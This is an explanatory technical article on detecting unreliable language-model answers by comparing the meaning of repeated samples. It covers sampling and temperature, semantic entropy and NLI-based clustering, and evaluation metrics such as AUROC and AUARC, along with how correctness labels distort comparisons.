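# Detecting unreliable language-model answers by the semantic similarity of repeated samples

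## What can disagreement between repeated answers reveal?

A language model predicts how a piece of text is likely to continue. Chat systems such as ChatGPT use language models to answer questions, and the answers tend to be fluent whether or not they are true. Researchers have developed methods for detecting doubtful answers without looking up the facts. A program asks the model the same question several times and measures how closely the answers agree in meaning. If they disagree widely, the answer may be unreliable, and the system can withhold it, flag it for the user or search for a source.

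Strong models still need such checks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, gave wrong answers to 59% of the AA-Omniscience questions that it did not get fully right. The rest were refusals or partly right answers. AA-Omniscience tests factual recall. Its original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, allows no search tools, and instructs models to answer only if confident.

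### How a model samples an answer

A model builds its answer from tokens, pieces of text that often run to three or four characters, as Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, explain. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A random draw picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the next step begins. The probability of a whole answer $s$ to a question $x$ is therefore a product,

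$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x),$$

where $s_i$ is the $i$-th token and $s_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before it. Since every draw affects the later ones, a single early draw can settle the matter: an answer that starts with "Mad" instead of "Par" has little choice about which capital it names.

Temperature controls how random the draws are. Before each draw the model computes a raw score $z_i$ for every token $i$, and the temperature $T$ enters when the program turns these scores into probabilities:

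$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1, those become about 0.69 and 0.31 at temperature 0.5, and at 0.1 the likelier token is chosen 98% of the time. At temperature zero the program always chooses the likeliest token, so asking again produces the same answer and reveals nothing. The methods here all rely on *sampled answers*, which are generated at a temperature above zero.

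Farquhar and colleagues draw their samples at temperature 1. They also draw one answer at 0.1, treat it as the model's best attempt, and grade it for correctness, so the graded answer need not be among the samples used to test it. It is unclear how much the exact temperature matters. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, found that it could change the results significantly, because samples must be varied enough to reveal uncertainty but accurate enough to represent the model. A year later, Farquhar and colleagues, largely the same group, found that the results were not very sensitive to the details of sampling. Users of some commercial models cannot choose the temperature. According to the documentation of LiteLLM, a tool for sending requests to different vendors' models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rejects any request that sets a temperature other than the default.

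### Why a missing fact makes answers vary

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. The model gave a different date in each of three attempts: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

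Kalai and colleagues' explanation starts with the first stage of training, in which a model fits the statistical patterns of a very large body of text. Spelling follows such patterns, but birthdays don't, because nothing else about a person narrows down the date, and for every correct date there are 364 incorrect ones. If the training text contained a person's birthday once or never, the model can still learn that the answer should look like a date, and its probability then spreads over many dates. Each sample is a new draw from that distribution. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a rough lower bound on the error rate after the first stage, equal to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model is expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

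Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to, because most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing can only raise a model's score.

Answers can vary for other reasons too. When the same researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3, though the word has only one. The model miscounted rather than lacking a fact. Some questions also have more than one good answer. In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) give the example of the year of the Philadelphia Eagles' latest Super Bowl win, as of 2023. The game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season, so a model that alternates between the two years is not making a mistake.

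*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, a survey by Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), describes the two sources of doubt using statisticians' terms. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a model's lack of knowledge, which more or better training data could fix, while *aleatoric* uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise that no amount of data removes. Only epistemic uncertainty points to a likely error. Lin and colleagues, like most of the literature, measure the two combined, so disagreement is a reason to check an answer but doesn't prove it false.

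### Confabulations and consistent errors

Farquhar and colleagues use the word *confabulation* for an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change it. In their example, a model is asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes names the protein variant KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not. A model can therefore confabulate on a question and still answer correctly in some samples.

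A *consistent error* is a wrong answer that the model gives nearly every time. It can come from training text that repeats a popular misconception or from a systematic fault in reasoning. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) use a stricter definition, counting an error as consistent only if fifteen samples drawn at temperature 0.5 all mean the same as the model's answer at temperature zero. Repeated sampling cannot expose such an error because the samples do not disagree. Tan and colleagues found that these errors do not become rarer in larger models.

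In practice there is no sharp line between the two kinds. If a model gives the same wrong answer with a probability of fourteen in fifteen, five samples will all repeat the error about 71% of the time and so agree perfectly. The 59% figure for GPT-6.2 Astra does not separate the two kinds either. In the procedure that Jackson and colleagues describe, a model answers each question only once, so wrong answers can be identified but there is no way to tell whether a second attempt would have changed them.

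### Why token probabilities mislead

Reading off the probability a model assigns to an answer takes less computation than sampling repeatedly, but that probability depends on the answer's wording as well as its meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) compares "It's Paris" with "The capital of France is Paris". As replies to a question about the French capital, they state the same fact but get different probabilities. Length alone can cause this. If each word were one token with a probability of 0.9, the short answer would score $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and the long one $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$. Some researchers correct for length by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities. Kuhn and colleagues note that this has worked in experiments but has little theoretical justification. It also doesn't correct for differences between phrasings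 of equal length.

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the deeper problem with two imaginary models that answer the question about France. The first gives "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The second gives "Paris" with 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Any score based only on these three numbers is the same for both models, so it rates them as equally uncertain. Adding up the probabilities of answers with the same meaning gives Paris 0.9 in the second model but only 0.5 in the first.

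Vendors do not always release token probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that GPT-5 series models respond to requests for them with the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", though the same user still obtained some from GPT-5.1. Access can also expand, as it did for GPT-4, which did not expose its probabilities when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments but later did.

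A *black-box method* avoids the problem because it needs only the model's text. A white-box method also reads token probabilities or the model's internal states. "Black-box" describes only access to the model that answers the questions, so the method may still use a second model to compare the answers, even one whose outputs are all available to the user. Lin and colleagues point out that this second model can be far smaller because it compares two answers and does not need the knowledge to produce them.

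### How a program compares two answers

The *similarity function* compares two answers and returns a number for how alike they are in meaning. The crudest option is to count shared words. The Jaccard similarity, one of the measures that Lin and colleagues tried, divides the number of words two texts share by the number of different words across both. "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Madrid" share five of seven words and score 0.71. "The capital of France is Paris" and "It's Paris" share only one of seven and score 0.14, so the two answers that agree score lower than the two that contradict each other.

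Most methods therefore use a trained model, usually of one of two types. A *natural language inference (NLI) model* takes two texts in order and divides probability among three possible relations: the first text entails the second, meaning that if the first is true the second must be too; it contradicts the second; or it is neutral towards it. The order matters because entailment can hold in only one direction. "Paris, on the Seine, is the capital of France" entails "Paris is the capital of France", but the shorter sentence does not entail the longer one because it leaves out the river. So Kuhn and colleagues treat two answers as equivalent only if each entails the other. They first attach the question to both answers, because "Paris" alone makes no claim and entails the full sentence only as a reply to the question about the capital. Lin and colleagues use a graded score instead, either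 the probability of entailment or one minus the probability of contradiction.

The other type is a *sentence encoder*, which turns a text into a vector: a long list of numbers, or *embedding*, that one can picture as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. Its training pushes texts with similar meanings towards similar directions. To compare two answers, a program takes the cosine of the angle between their vectors $u$ and $v$:

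$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

This *cosine similarity* is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.71. An encoder has to read each answer only once, whereas an NLI model has to read the answers in pairs. But a general-purpose encoder usually encodes the answers without the question, so two answers can score as high for sharing a topic as for sharing a fact.

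### The common template

With a similarity function in hand, the rest follows a pattern that Lin and colleagues set out in three steps and Hoche and colleagues later wrote as a formula:

1. Draw $n$ sampled answers $s_1, \dots, s_n$ to one question.
2. Apply the similarity function to every pair and enter the results in a *similarity matrix* $S$, a table with $n$ rows and $n$ columns in which $S_{ij}$ is the similarity of answer $i$ to answer $j$.
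3. Summarise the matrix in one number with a formula $F$, the *aggregator*, so that $U = F(S)$.

The number $U$ is the *uncertainty score* of the question, and it should be higher when the answers disagree more. A very simple aggregator subtracts the average similarity from 1. A better-known one, semantic entropy, measures how the answers are spread across groups that share a meaning. Researchers can often replace the similarity function without changing the aggregator, and vice versa.

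A *confidence score* describes one particular answer, whereas uncertainty describes the question, and confidence is higher when the other samples agree with that answer. Lin and colleagues compare uncertainty to the variance of a bell curve, and confidence to how many standard deviations a particular value lies from the centre. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs to know about that answer, and in their experiments confidence was the more reliable guide to whether a given response was correct. Neither score is the probability that an answer is correct. Lin and colleagues require only that the scores put answers in a useful order, and leave converting them into calibrated percentages to a further step.

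A single invented example can carry the different methods. The question is "What is the capital of Australia?", and a model has returned five sampled answers:

| Answer | Text | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Canberra. | Canberra |
| 2 | It's Canberra. | Canberra |
| 3 | The capital of Australia is Canberra. | Canberra |
| 4 | The capital of Australia is Sydney. | Sydney |
| 5 | Sydney is Australia's capital. | Sydney |

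Canberra is correct. Answers 3 and 4 contradict each other although they differ by only one word, and answers 1 and 3 agree although their wording is very different, so a similarity function based on wording will group the five answers badly. An ideal function would produce two groups, of three and two. The uncertainty score would then be the same if Sydney had the majority instead, because nothing in the matrix depends on which city is the capital. Confidence scores would be higher for answers naming whichever city came up three times.

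## How is a detector of unreliable answers scored?

An uncertainty score is useful if wrong answers tend to get higher scores than right ones. To test this, researchers ask a model questions with known answers and give each reply a *correctness label*, either right or wrong. They then check how well the uncertainty scores separate wrong answers from right ones. The result depends on the detector, but also on how the researchers summarise the comparison and how accurate their labels are.

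### AUROC: how often a wrong answer outranks a right one

Suppose a model has answered four questions, and a detector has given the answers uncertainty scores of 0.1 (right), 0.2 (right), 0.3 (wrong) and 0.4 (right). The most common summary is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every possible cut-off, the curve plots the share of wrong answers that score above it against the share of right answers that do. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one:

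$$\text{AUROC} = P(U_{\text{wrong}} > U_{\text{right}}).$$

Here the wrong answer forms a pair with each of the three right ones. Its score of 0.3 is higher than two of their scores (0.1 and 0.2) but lower than the third (0.4), so the AUROC is 2/3. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. Ties count as half, which matters for scores that take only a few values, such as the number of different answers among five samples.

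The share of right answers does not affect AUROC by itself, because AUROC only compares right answers with wrong ones. Suppose we add, for each right answer, another right answer with almost the same uncertainty. The model's accuracy rises from 3/4 to 6/7, but the wrong answer now ranks above four of the six right answers, so AUROC stays at 2/3. AUROC can still differ between two models, since one model's mistakes may be harder to detect.

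### AUARC: how much accuracy improves when a system rejects answers

A system can use uncertainty scores to decline the questions it is most likely to get wrong. *AUARC*, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, is the average accuracy of the answers it keeps as it rejects more and more of them, starting with the most uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues use the name AURAC for the same idea. In the example there are four steps:

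| Uncertainty scores of the answers kept | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 3/4 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 2/3 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 |

The mean of the right-hand column is about 0.854. Rejecting answers in random order leaves the expected accuracy at 3/4 throughout, so random rejection has an AUARC of 0.75. A perfect ranking, which rejects the wrong answer first, has an AUARC of (3/4 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.9375.

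Unlike AUROC, AUARC depends on the model's base accuracy. Adding the twins raises it from 0.854 to 0.927, although the detector ranks answers no better. On real benchmarks this effect can be far larger than any difference between detectors. In the experiments of Lin and colleagues, OPT, an older open model, got only 8.6% of its sampled answers to one set of questions right, so even a perfect ranking of those questions would have had an AUARC of only 23.3%. GPT-3.5 got 87.4% right on an easier set, so rejecting answers at random gave an AUARC of 87.4%.

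One remedy is to measure how far a detector gets from random to perfect:

$$\frac{\text{AUARC}_{\text{detector}} - \text{AUARC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUARC}_{\text{perfect}} - \text{AUARC}_{\text{random}}} = \frac{0.854 - 0.75}{0.9375 - 0.75} \approx 0.556.$$

With the twins added this becomes 0.572, so rescaling removes most of the effect of base accuracy. Rescaling can also reverse a comparison between models. On the same trivia questions, one of Lin and colleagues' scores had an AUARC of 85.0% for the open model LLaMA and 95.2% for GPT-3.5. For LLaMA, random rejection would have given 61.2% and perfect rejection 87.0%, so the score achieved 92% of the possible gain over random rejection. For GPT-3.5, the limits were 87.4% and 99.1%, so the score achieved only 66% of the possible gain.

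Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) use this rescaled measure, which they call the *prediction-rejection ratio*, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*. The ratio is 0 for random rejection, 1 for a perfect ranking and negative for a detector that does worse than chance. It can average any measure of quality, so a partly right answer can count as 0.6. AUROC requires each answer to be labelled right or wrong, so researchers have to choose a quality threshold. Vashurin and colleagues argue that these choices have been so arbitrary that AUROCs from different papers can't be compared.

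### Why a good ranking is not a probability

AUROC, AUARC and the prediction-rejection ratio depend only on the order of the uncertainty scores, so dividing every score by ten would not change these metrics. Even an AUROC of 1 therefore does not show whether a score of 0.3 means a 5% or a 50% chance of error.

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so about 80% of the answers given a confidence of 80% should be right. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is computed by sorting answers into bins by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Subtracting the four example scores from 1 gives confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. With two answers to a bin, the upper bin has an average confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 1, while the lower bin has an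 average confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.5. Both gaps are 0.15, so the ECE is 0.15. Halving every confidence raises the ECE to 0.375 but leaves the AUROC at 2/3. A detector that assigned a confidence of 0.75 to every answer would be perfectly calibrated here, with an ECE of 0, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because its scores give no basis for choosing which answers to reject.

Researchers use labelled questions to learn a conversion from uncertainty scores to probabilities. Hoche and colleagues fit one on held-out questions, using the same procedure for every method. Vashurin and colleagues compare two conversions. One replaces each score with the average quality of answers in its bin, which can change the order of the answers. The other, isotonic regression, fits a curve that moves in only one direction, which keeps the order. In either case, a low calibration error is partly due to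 the conversion.

### Benchmark questions and the usual procedure

Most experiments use a few public datasets of questions with reference answers:

| Dataset | Content |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions |
| Natural Questions | Real Google Search queries; the NQ-Open version has questions that need no source text |
| SQuAD | Reading-comprehension questions on Wikipedia passages |
| CoQA | Conversational questions about a passage |
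| BioASQ | Life-science questions from an annual challenge |
| SVAMP | Elementary-school arithmetic word problems |

Whether the model sees the accompanying passage makes a large difference. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages because recent models got too few questions wrong when given them. Lin and colleagues supplied the passages for CoQA but tested TriviaQA and Natural Questions from memory. For SQuAD, *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) included the passages, while *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) left them out. A result on SQuAD may therefore reflect either reading comprehension or recall. A question written about one passage can also become vague without it, so some of the disagreement among the sampled answers comes from the question rather than a gap in the model's knowledge.

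Farquhar and colleagues drew 400 test questions from each dataset. For each question, they took ten samples and graded a separate answer generated at low temperature. *The Illusion of Progress* uses the same sampling scheme. Hoche and colleagues took 20 samples per question and graded the answer generated at temperature zero. Lin and colleagues also took 20 samples but graded all of them.

### Predicting a question's accuracy or one answer's

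Grading every sample lets researchers set a detector two tasks. The first is to predict a question's *expected accuracy*, the share of its sampled answers that are right. In the Australian example, three samples name Canberra and two name Sydney, so the expected accuracy is 0.6. AUARC can use this fraction, but AUROC cannot because it requires right-or-wrong labels.

The second task is to predict whether a particular answer is right, which requires a confidence score. The highest possible score is higher on this task, because a perfect detector could keep the right samples and reject the wrong ones within a single question. In Lin and colleagues' results for LLaMA on Natural Questions, the highest possible AUARC is 47.7% for expected accuracy and 57.7% for individual answers.

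Farquhar and colleagues compute an uncertainty score for the whole question but use it to predict whether one low-temperature answer is correct. This can penalise a detector that works as intended. If a model gives Canberra a probability of 60% and Sydney 40%, its answer at temperature 0.1 will almost always be Canberra. The benchmark then pairs a correct answer with a high uncertainty score, which lowers the AUROC even though the score reflects the model's uncertainty. Hoche and colleagues repeated their experiments with labels based on a majority vote over the samples and reached the same conclusions.

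### Who decides whether an answer is right?

People can grade a few hundred answers, but large experiments need automatic labels. Many papers use ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap designed to judge summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the model's answer and the reference answer, allowing gaps. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the model's answer, and recall is its length divided by the length of the reference answer. The usual score is F1, the harmonic mean of the two. An answer counts as right if its F1 exceeds a threshold.

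If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra" has an F1 of 1. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 1/6, so its F1 is 2/7 (about 0.29). This is below the common thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5, so the correct answer is labelled wrong. If the reference is instead the full sentence, the wrong answer "The capital of Australia is Sydney" matches five of the six words, scores 0.83 and is labelled correct. Using recall alone would avoid the penalty for length, but as Santilli and colleagues point out, it would also accept an answer that lists several wrong candidates alongside the right one.

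Thresholds vary between papers, and later papers sometimes report a different threshold from the one in the original. Farquhar and colleagues' article gives a threshold of 0.5 on a related word-overlap score for short answers, but Santilli and colleagues and *The Illusion of Progress* both report it as 0.3.

The main alternative is a *judge model*, a language model that takes the question, the reference and the answer and classifies the answer as right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-4 in this role for sentence-length answers, because a full sentence overlaps too little with a short reference. Lin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate each answer from 0 to 1 and counted anything above 0.7 as right. They checked its classifications by hand and found that about 95% were correct.

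*The Illusion of Progress* compares labels from ROUGE-L and from a judge model, GPT-4o mini, with human verdicts on 200 answers to Natural Questions, each graded by three people. The graders agreed with only 40% of ROUGE-L's "wrong" labels, but with 74% of the judge's. Each method caught 96% of the answers that the graders considered wrong. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so ROUGE-L looks worse here than it would on ordinary answers. Across the three full datasets, the judge agreed with 73% of ROUGE-L's "wrong" labels for a Llama model and 63% for a Mistral model.

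Santilli and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after four people graded each of 450 randomly chosen answers from the model Qwen2.5-7B. The human grades agreed best with those from a large language model given a grading prompt and those from AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether one text is consistent with another. How well ROUGE-L F1 agreed with the human grades depended heavily on the threshold, and the best threshold differed between datasets.

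### When label errors change the ranking of detectors

Incorrect labels do not always make a comparison unfair. Santilli and colleagues show mathematically that it depends on whether the errors are related to the uncertainty scores. Let $a$ be the share of "right" labels that are correct and $b$ the share of "wrong" labels that are correct. If the errors have nothing to do with the scores, their formula simplifies to

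$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (a + b - 1)(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5).$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.8$, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 appears to have 0.71, and one with 0.70 appears to have 0.64. Both scores move towards 0.5, but the better detector still scores higher as long as $a + b$ is greater than 1.

The ranking of detectors can change if the same property of an answer affects both its label and its uncertainty score. Length is the clearest example. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities, so a detector based on an answer's probability will treat long answers as uncertain. ROUGE-L F1 also falls with length. In the example above, "Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" are both right, but ROUGE-L labels the longer one wrong. A detector that only counts words would give the longer answer the higher uncertainty score and be credited with detecting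 an error, even though the answer is right.

Santilli and colleagues scored eight detection methods on four datasets and four models, changing only the source of the correctness labels. The ranking of the methods varied across the seven sources they compared. Counting an answer's tokens or characters was competitive when the labels were based on word overlap or embeddings, but came last when they came from judge models.

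*The Illusion of Progress* also reports large changes. On Mistral's answers to Natural Questions, perplexity, which rates an answer by the average log-probability of its tokens, had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with judge labels. The paper reports this as a fall of 45.9%, but that figure divides the difference by the lower value. Relative to the starting value, the fall is 31%. Semantic entropy ranked fourth of six methods with ROUGE-L labels and first with judge labels. For Llama on TriviaQA, however, perplexity's AUROC rose from 0.733 with ROUGE-L labels to 0.789 with judge labels.

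By contrast, in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024), replacing word-overlap labels with judge labels lowered the AUROCs of six methods by 0.08 to 0.10 but did not change their ranking. These results are for short answers from a model with 8 billion parameters. We would expect this pattern if the label errors were unrelated to the methods' scores. The ranking may have stayed the same because short answers leave less room for differences in length.

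### Is length itself a sign of error?

Length would be a legitimate clue if wrong answers were longer, but the evidence is mixed. *The Illusion of Progress* found that they were, even with judge labels. With five example answers in the prompt, the average length of ten samples gave an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, against 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. But Santilli and colleagues found length to be the weakest of their methods under judge labels.

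The instructions to the models may explain part of the difference. Santilli and colleagues asked for one brief but complete sentence, which would make answers more uniform in length. *The Illusion of Progress* asked for concise answers, but its models often didn't give them, so a long answer may have been a sign of error. The two papers also measured length differently. One used the length of a single answer, while the best-performing version in the other used the average over ten samples. Length probably helps detect unreliable answers in some settings, but a detector that relied on it could fail when the prompt changed.

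*The Illusion of Progress* also reports that the scores of several detectors correlate strongly with answer length, and suggests that these methods mainly detect length. The correlation alone cannot establish this, because if wrong answers tend to be longer, the scores of any detector that finds wrong answers will correlate with length.

Its repetition experiment is more informative about the labels. The researchers lengthened Mistral's answers by duplicating sentences, which added no new facts. Detection still appeared to improve when scored with ROUGE-L labels, with AUROC on Natural Questions rising from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions.

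### What a fair comparison needs

These findings favour judge models over word overlap, provided researchers first check the judge against human verdicts on the dataset they are using. Santilli and colleagues also warn that if the same model compares the sampled answers and grades the final one, its errors in the two tasks may be correlated and inflate the detector's score. Using different models for the two tasks reduces that risk. Researchers can test whether a more complicated detector adds anything by comparing it with a simple baseline based on answer length, scored with the same labels.

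A single judge model can't reliably show which of two detectors is better when their scores are close. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, found that an AUROC based on one judge can have a standard deviation of up to 0.04, or a margin of about 0.08 (two standard deviations) either way. They recommend computing the AUROC separately for several judge models and prompts and averaging the results. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten brought little further benefit.

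Researchers should also choose the labels before they see the results. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested how much a biased choice could improve a method's ranking by picking, for each method, the labels that favoured it most. A method based on the least likely token in an answer finished in the top three in 12.5% of comparisons under the averaged judges and in 50% with hand-picked labels.

Some tasks avoid the problem because a program can check the answer exactly. Ielanskyi and colleagues used computer code that must pass tests and text that must meet stated constraints. But doing well on such tasks is little evidence that a detector can spot a wrong date or name.

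A measured AUROC would have sampling error even if every label were correct. With 400 questions, half of them answered wrongly, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.02. A lead of 0.01 or 0.02 on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that one detector is better than another, but a lead that recurs across many models and datasets is much stronger evidence.

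## How does semantic entropy group answers by meaning?

Semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. The score is zero when every answer means the same thing. It rises as the answers split into more groups, or into groups of more equal size. Kuhn and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues published a revised version in *Nature* in 2024.

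### Sorting the answers into clusters

A program sorts the sampled answers into semantic clusters one at a time. The first answer starts a cluster. The program compares each later answer with one member of every existing cluster, usually its first. For each comparison, it attaches the question to both answers and runs an NLI model twice, once in each direction. If the model predicts entailment both times, the new answer joins that cluster. An answer that matches no cluster starts a new one.

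In the Australian example, answer 1 ("Canberra.") starts the first cluster, and answers 2 and 3 match it and join. Answer 4 ("The capital of Australia is Sydney.") contradicts answer 1, so it starts a second cluster. Answer 5 doesn't match answer 1 but matches answer 4, so it joins the second cluster. This gives the ideal grouping, with three answers for Canberra and two for Sydney.

Five answers form ten pairs, but the program needed only five comparisons because sameness of meaning is *transitive*: if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Since answers 1 and 3 mean the same, the program can compare answer 4 with answer 1 and skip answer 3, which differs from answer 4 by a single word.

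To judge whether one answer entails another, Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, an NLI model with a few hundred million parameters. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 instead. The algorithm has hardly changed since. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) still uses a DeBERTa model and compares each answer with one representative answer from each cluster.

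### From clusters to a score

The probability of a meaning $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that express it, and semantic entropy is the entropy of the resulting distribution:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x).$$

The logarithm is natural, so entropy is measured in *nats*. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect of grouping with two imaginary models asked to name the capital of France. Without grouping, both have an entropy of 0.94. Grouping leaves the first model at 0.94 but lowers the second to 0.33, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" now count as one answer.

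No program can list every answer that a model might give, so in practice the score is an estimate from the samples. Farquhar and colleagues add up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each cluster $C_i$ and divide by the total over all clusters:

$$P(C_i \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i} p(s \mid x)}{\sum_j \sum_{s \in C_j} p(s \mid x)}.$$

The division is necessary because the probabilities are corrected for length, and corrected probabilities can add up to more than 1. Suppose the five answers about Australia have corrected probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5. The Canberra cluster then totals 2.5 and the Sydney cluster 1.0. Dividing each total by their sum, 3.5, gives shares of about 0.71 and 0.29, and a semantic entropy of 0.60.

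*Discrete semantic entropy* ignores the probabilities and uses each cluster's share of the samples. With three answers for Canberra and two for Sydney, it is

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4) \approx 0.673.$$

This version is therefore a black-box method. Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well as the weighted version. Its entropy is at most $\ln n$ for $n$ samples, or 1.609 for five. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides by this maximum to compare runs with different numbers of samples, which would turn 0.673 into 0.42. A small sample can still miss rare meanings and understate the entropy.

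The simplest score is the *number of semantic sets*, a count of the clusters. It is 2 for the Australian answers and would still be 2 if four of them named Canberra and one named Sydney.

### The formula that changed between the two papers

Kuhn and colleagues' original estimate was

$$SE(x) \approx -\frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{i=1}^{|C|} \log p(C_i \mid x),$$

where $|C|$ is the number of clusters found. They described it as unbiased. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, pointed out that this would hold only if the clusters in the sum were themselves random draws, with likely clusters appearing more often. In Kuhn and colleagues' code each cluster appears once, so a rare meaning has as much weight as a common one.

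In the French example, if all the listed answers appear among the samples, the 2023 formula gives 1.30 for the first model and 1.20 for the second. The correct values are 0.94 and 0.33. The formula loses most of the difference that grouping was meant to show because it gives London, with a probability of 0.1, the same weight as Paris, with 0.9.

Aichberger and colleagues compared the two formulas on three datasets and four sizes of OPT, and the corrected one had the higher AUROC in all twelve cases. The gains on TriviaQA and CoQA were modest, between 0.014 and 0.027. TruthfulQA is a set of about 800 questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. On it, the old formula scored between 0.41 and 0.51, no better than chance, while the corrected one scored between 0.78 and 0.90.

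Farquhar and colleagues had made the same change. In a blog post about the *Nature* article, they wrote that the change gave much better results, although they believed the two formulas should have the same expected value. They also disclosed that bugs in the 2023 code had made the earlier results much worse.

### How far one wrong verdict moves the score

NLI models make mistakes, and with only a few samples a single mistake matters. Five answers can form clusters in several ways:

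| Cluster sizes | Number of semantic sets | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 2 | 0.500 |
| 3, 2 | 2 | 0.673 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 3 | 1.055 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 1.609 |

Suppose the NLI model wrongly matches answer 4 with answer 1. One Sydney answer then joins the Canberra cluster, leaving the other alone, and the score falls from 0.673 to 0.500. If the model makes the same mistake with answer 5, the score falls to zero and no longer shows any disagreement. A missed match raises the score instead. If the model's only mistake is failing to match answer 3 with answer 1, the score rises from 0.673 to 1.055.

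If all five answers to another question say "Canberra" in different words, one missed match produces clusters of four and one, and a score of 0.500. A wrong merge on the first question and a wrong split on this one would therefore leave a detector unable to distinguish answers that differ in meaning from answers that all agree.

Kuhn and colleagues checked their NLI model against 300 hand-labelled examples from each dataset, and it was right on 92.7% of the TriviaQA examples and about 95% of the CoQA examples. But the algorithm makes several comparisons per question. If errors were independent and occurred at the TriviaQA rate, five comparisons would include at least one error about 32% of the time. Accuracy fell to 61% at a temperature of 1.5, because many answers had become nonsensical strings of words from the passage. *Anchor and Check* (2026) audited 200 merged pairs and found that 8%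 of the merges were clearly wrong.

Other errors come from the merge rule. Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 Chat when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples said 1998 and others 1 October 1998, which was the correct date. The full date entails the year, but not vice versa, so the algorithm separated the answers and gave the question a high score. This followed the strict rule correctly, but nobody asking the question would have seen a disagreement. The blog post reports the opposite error on a question about which organ encephalitis inflames. The system merged "brain" with "central nervous system", which are different answers in that context.

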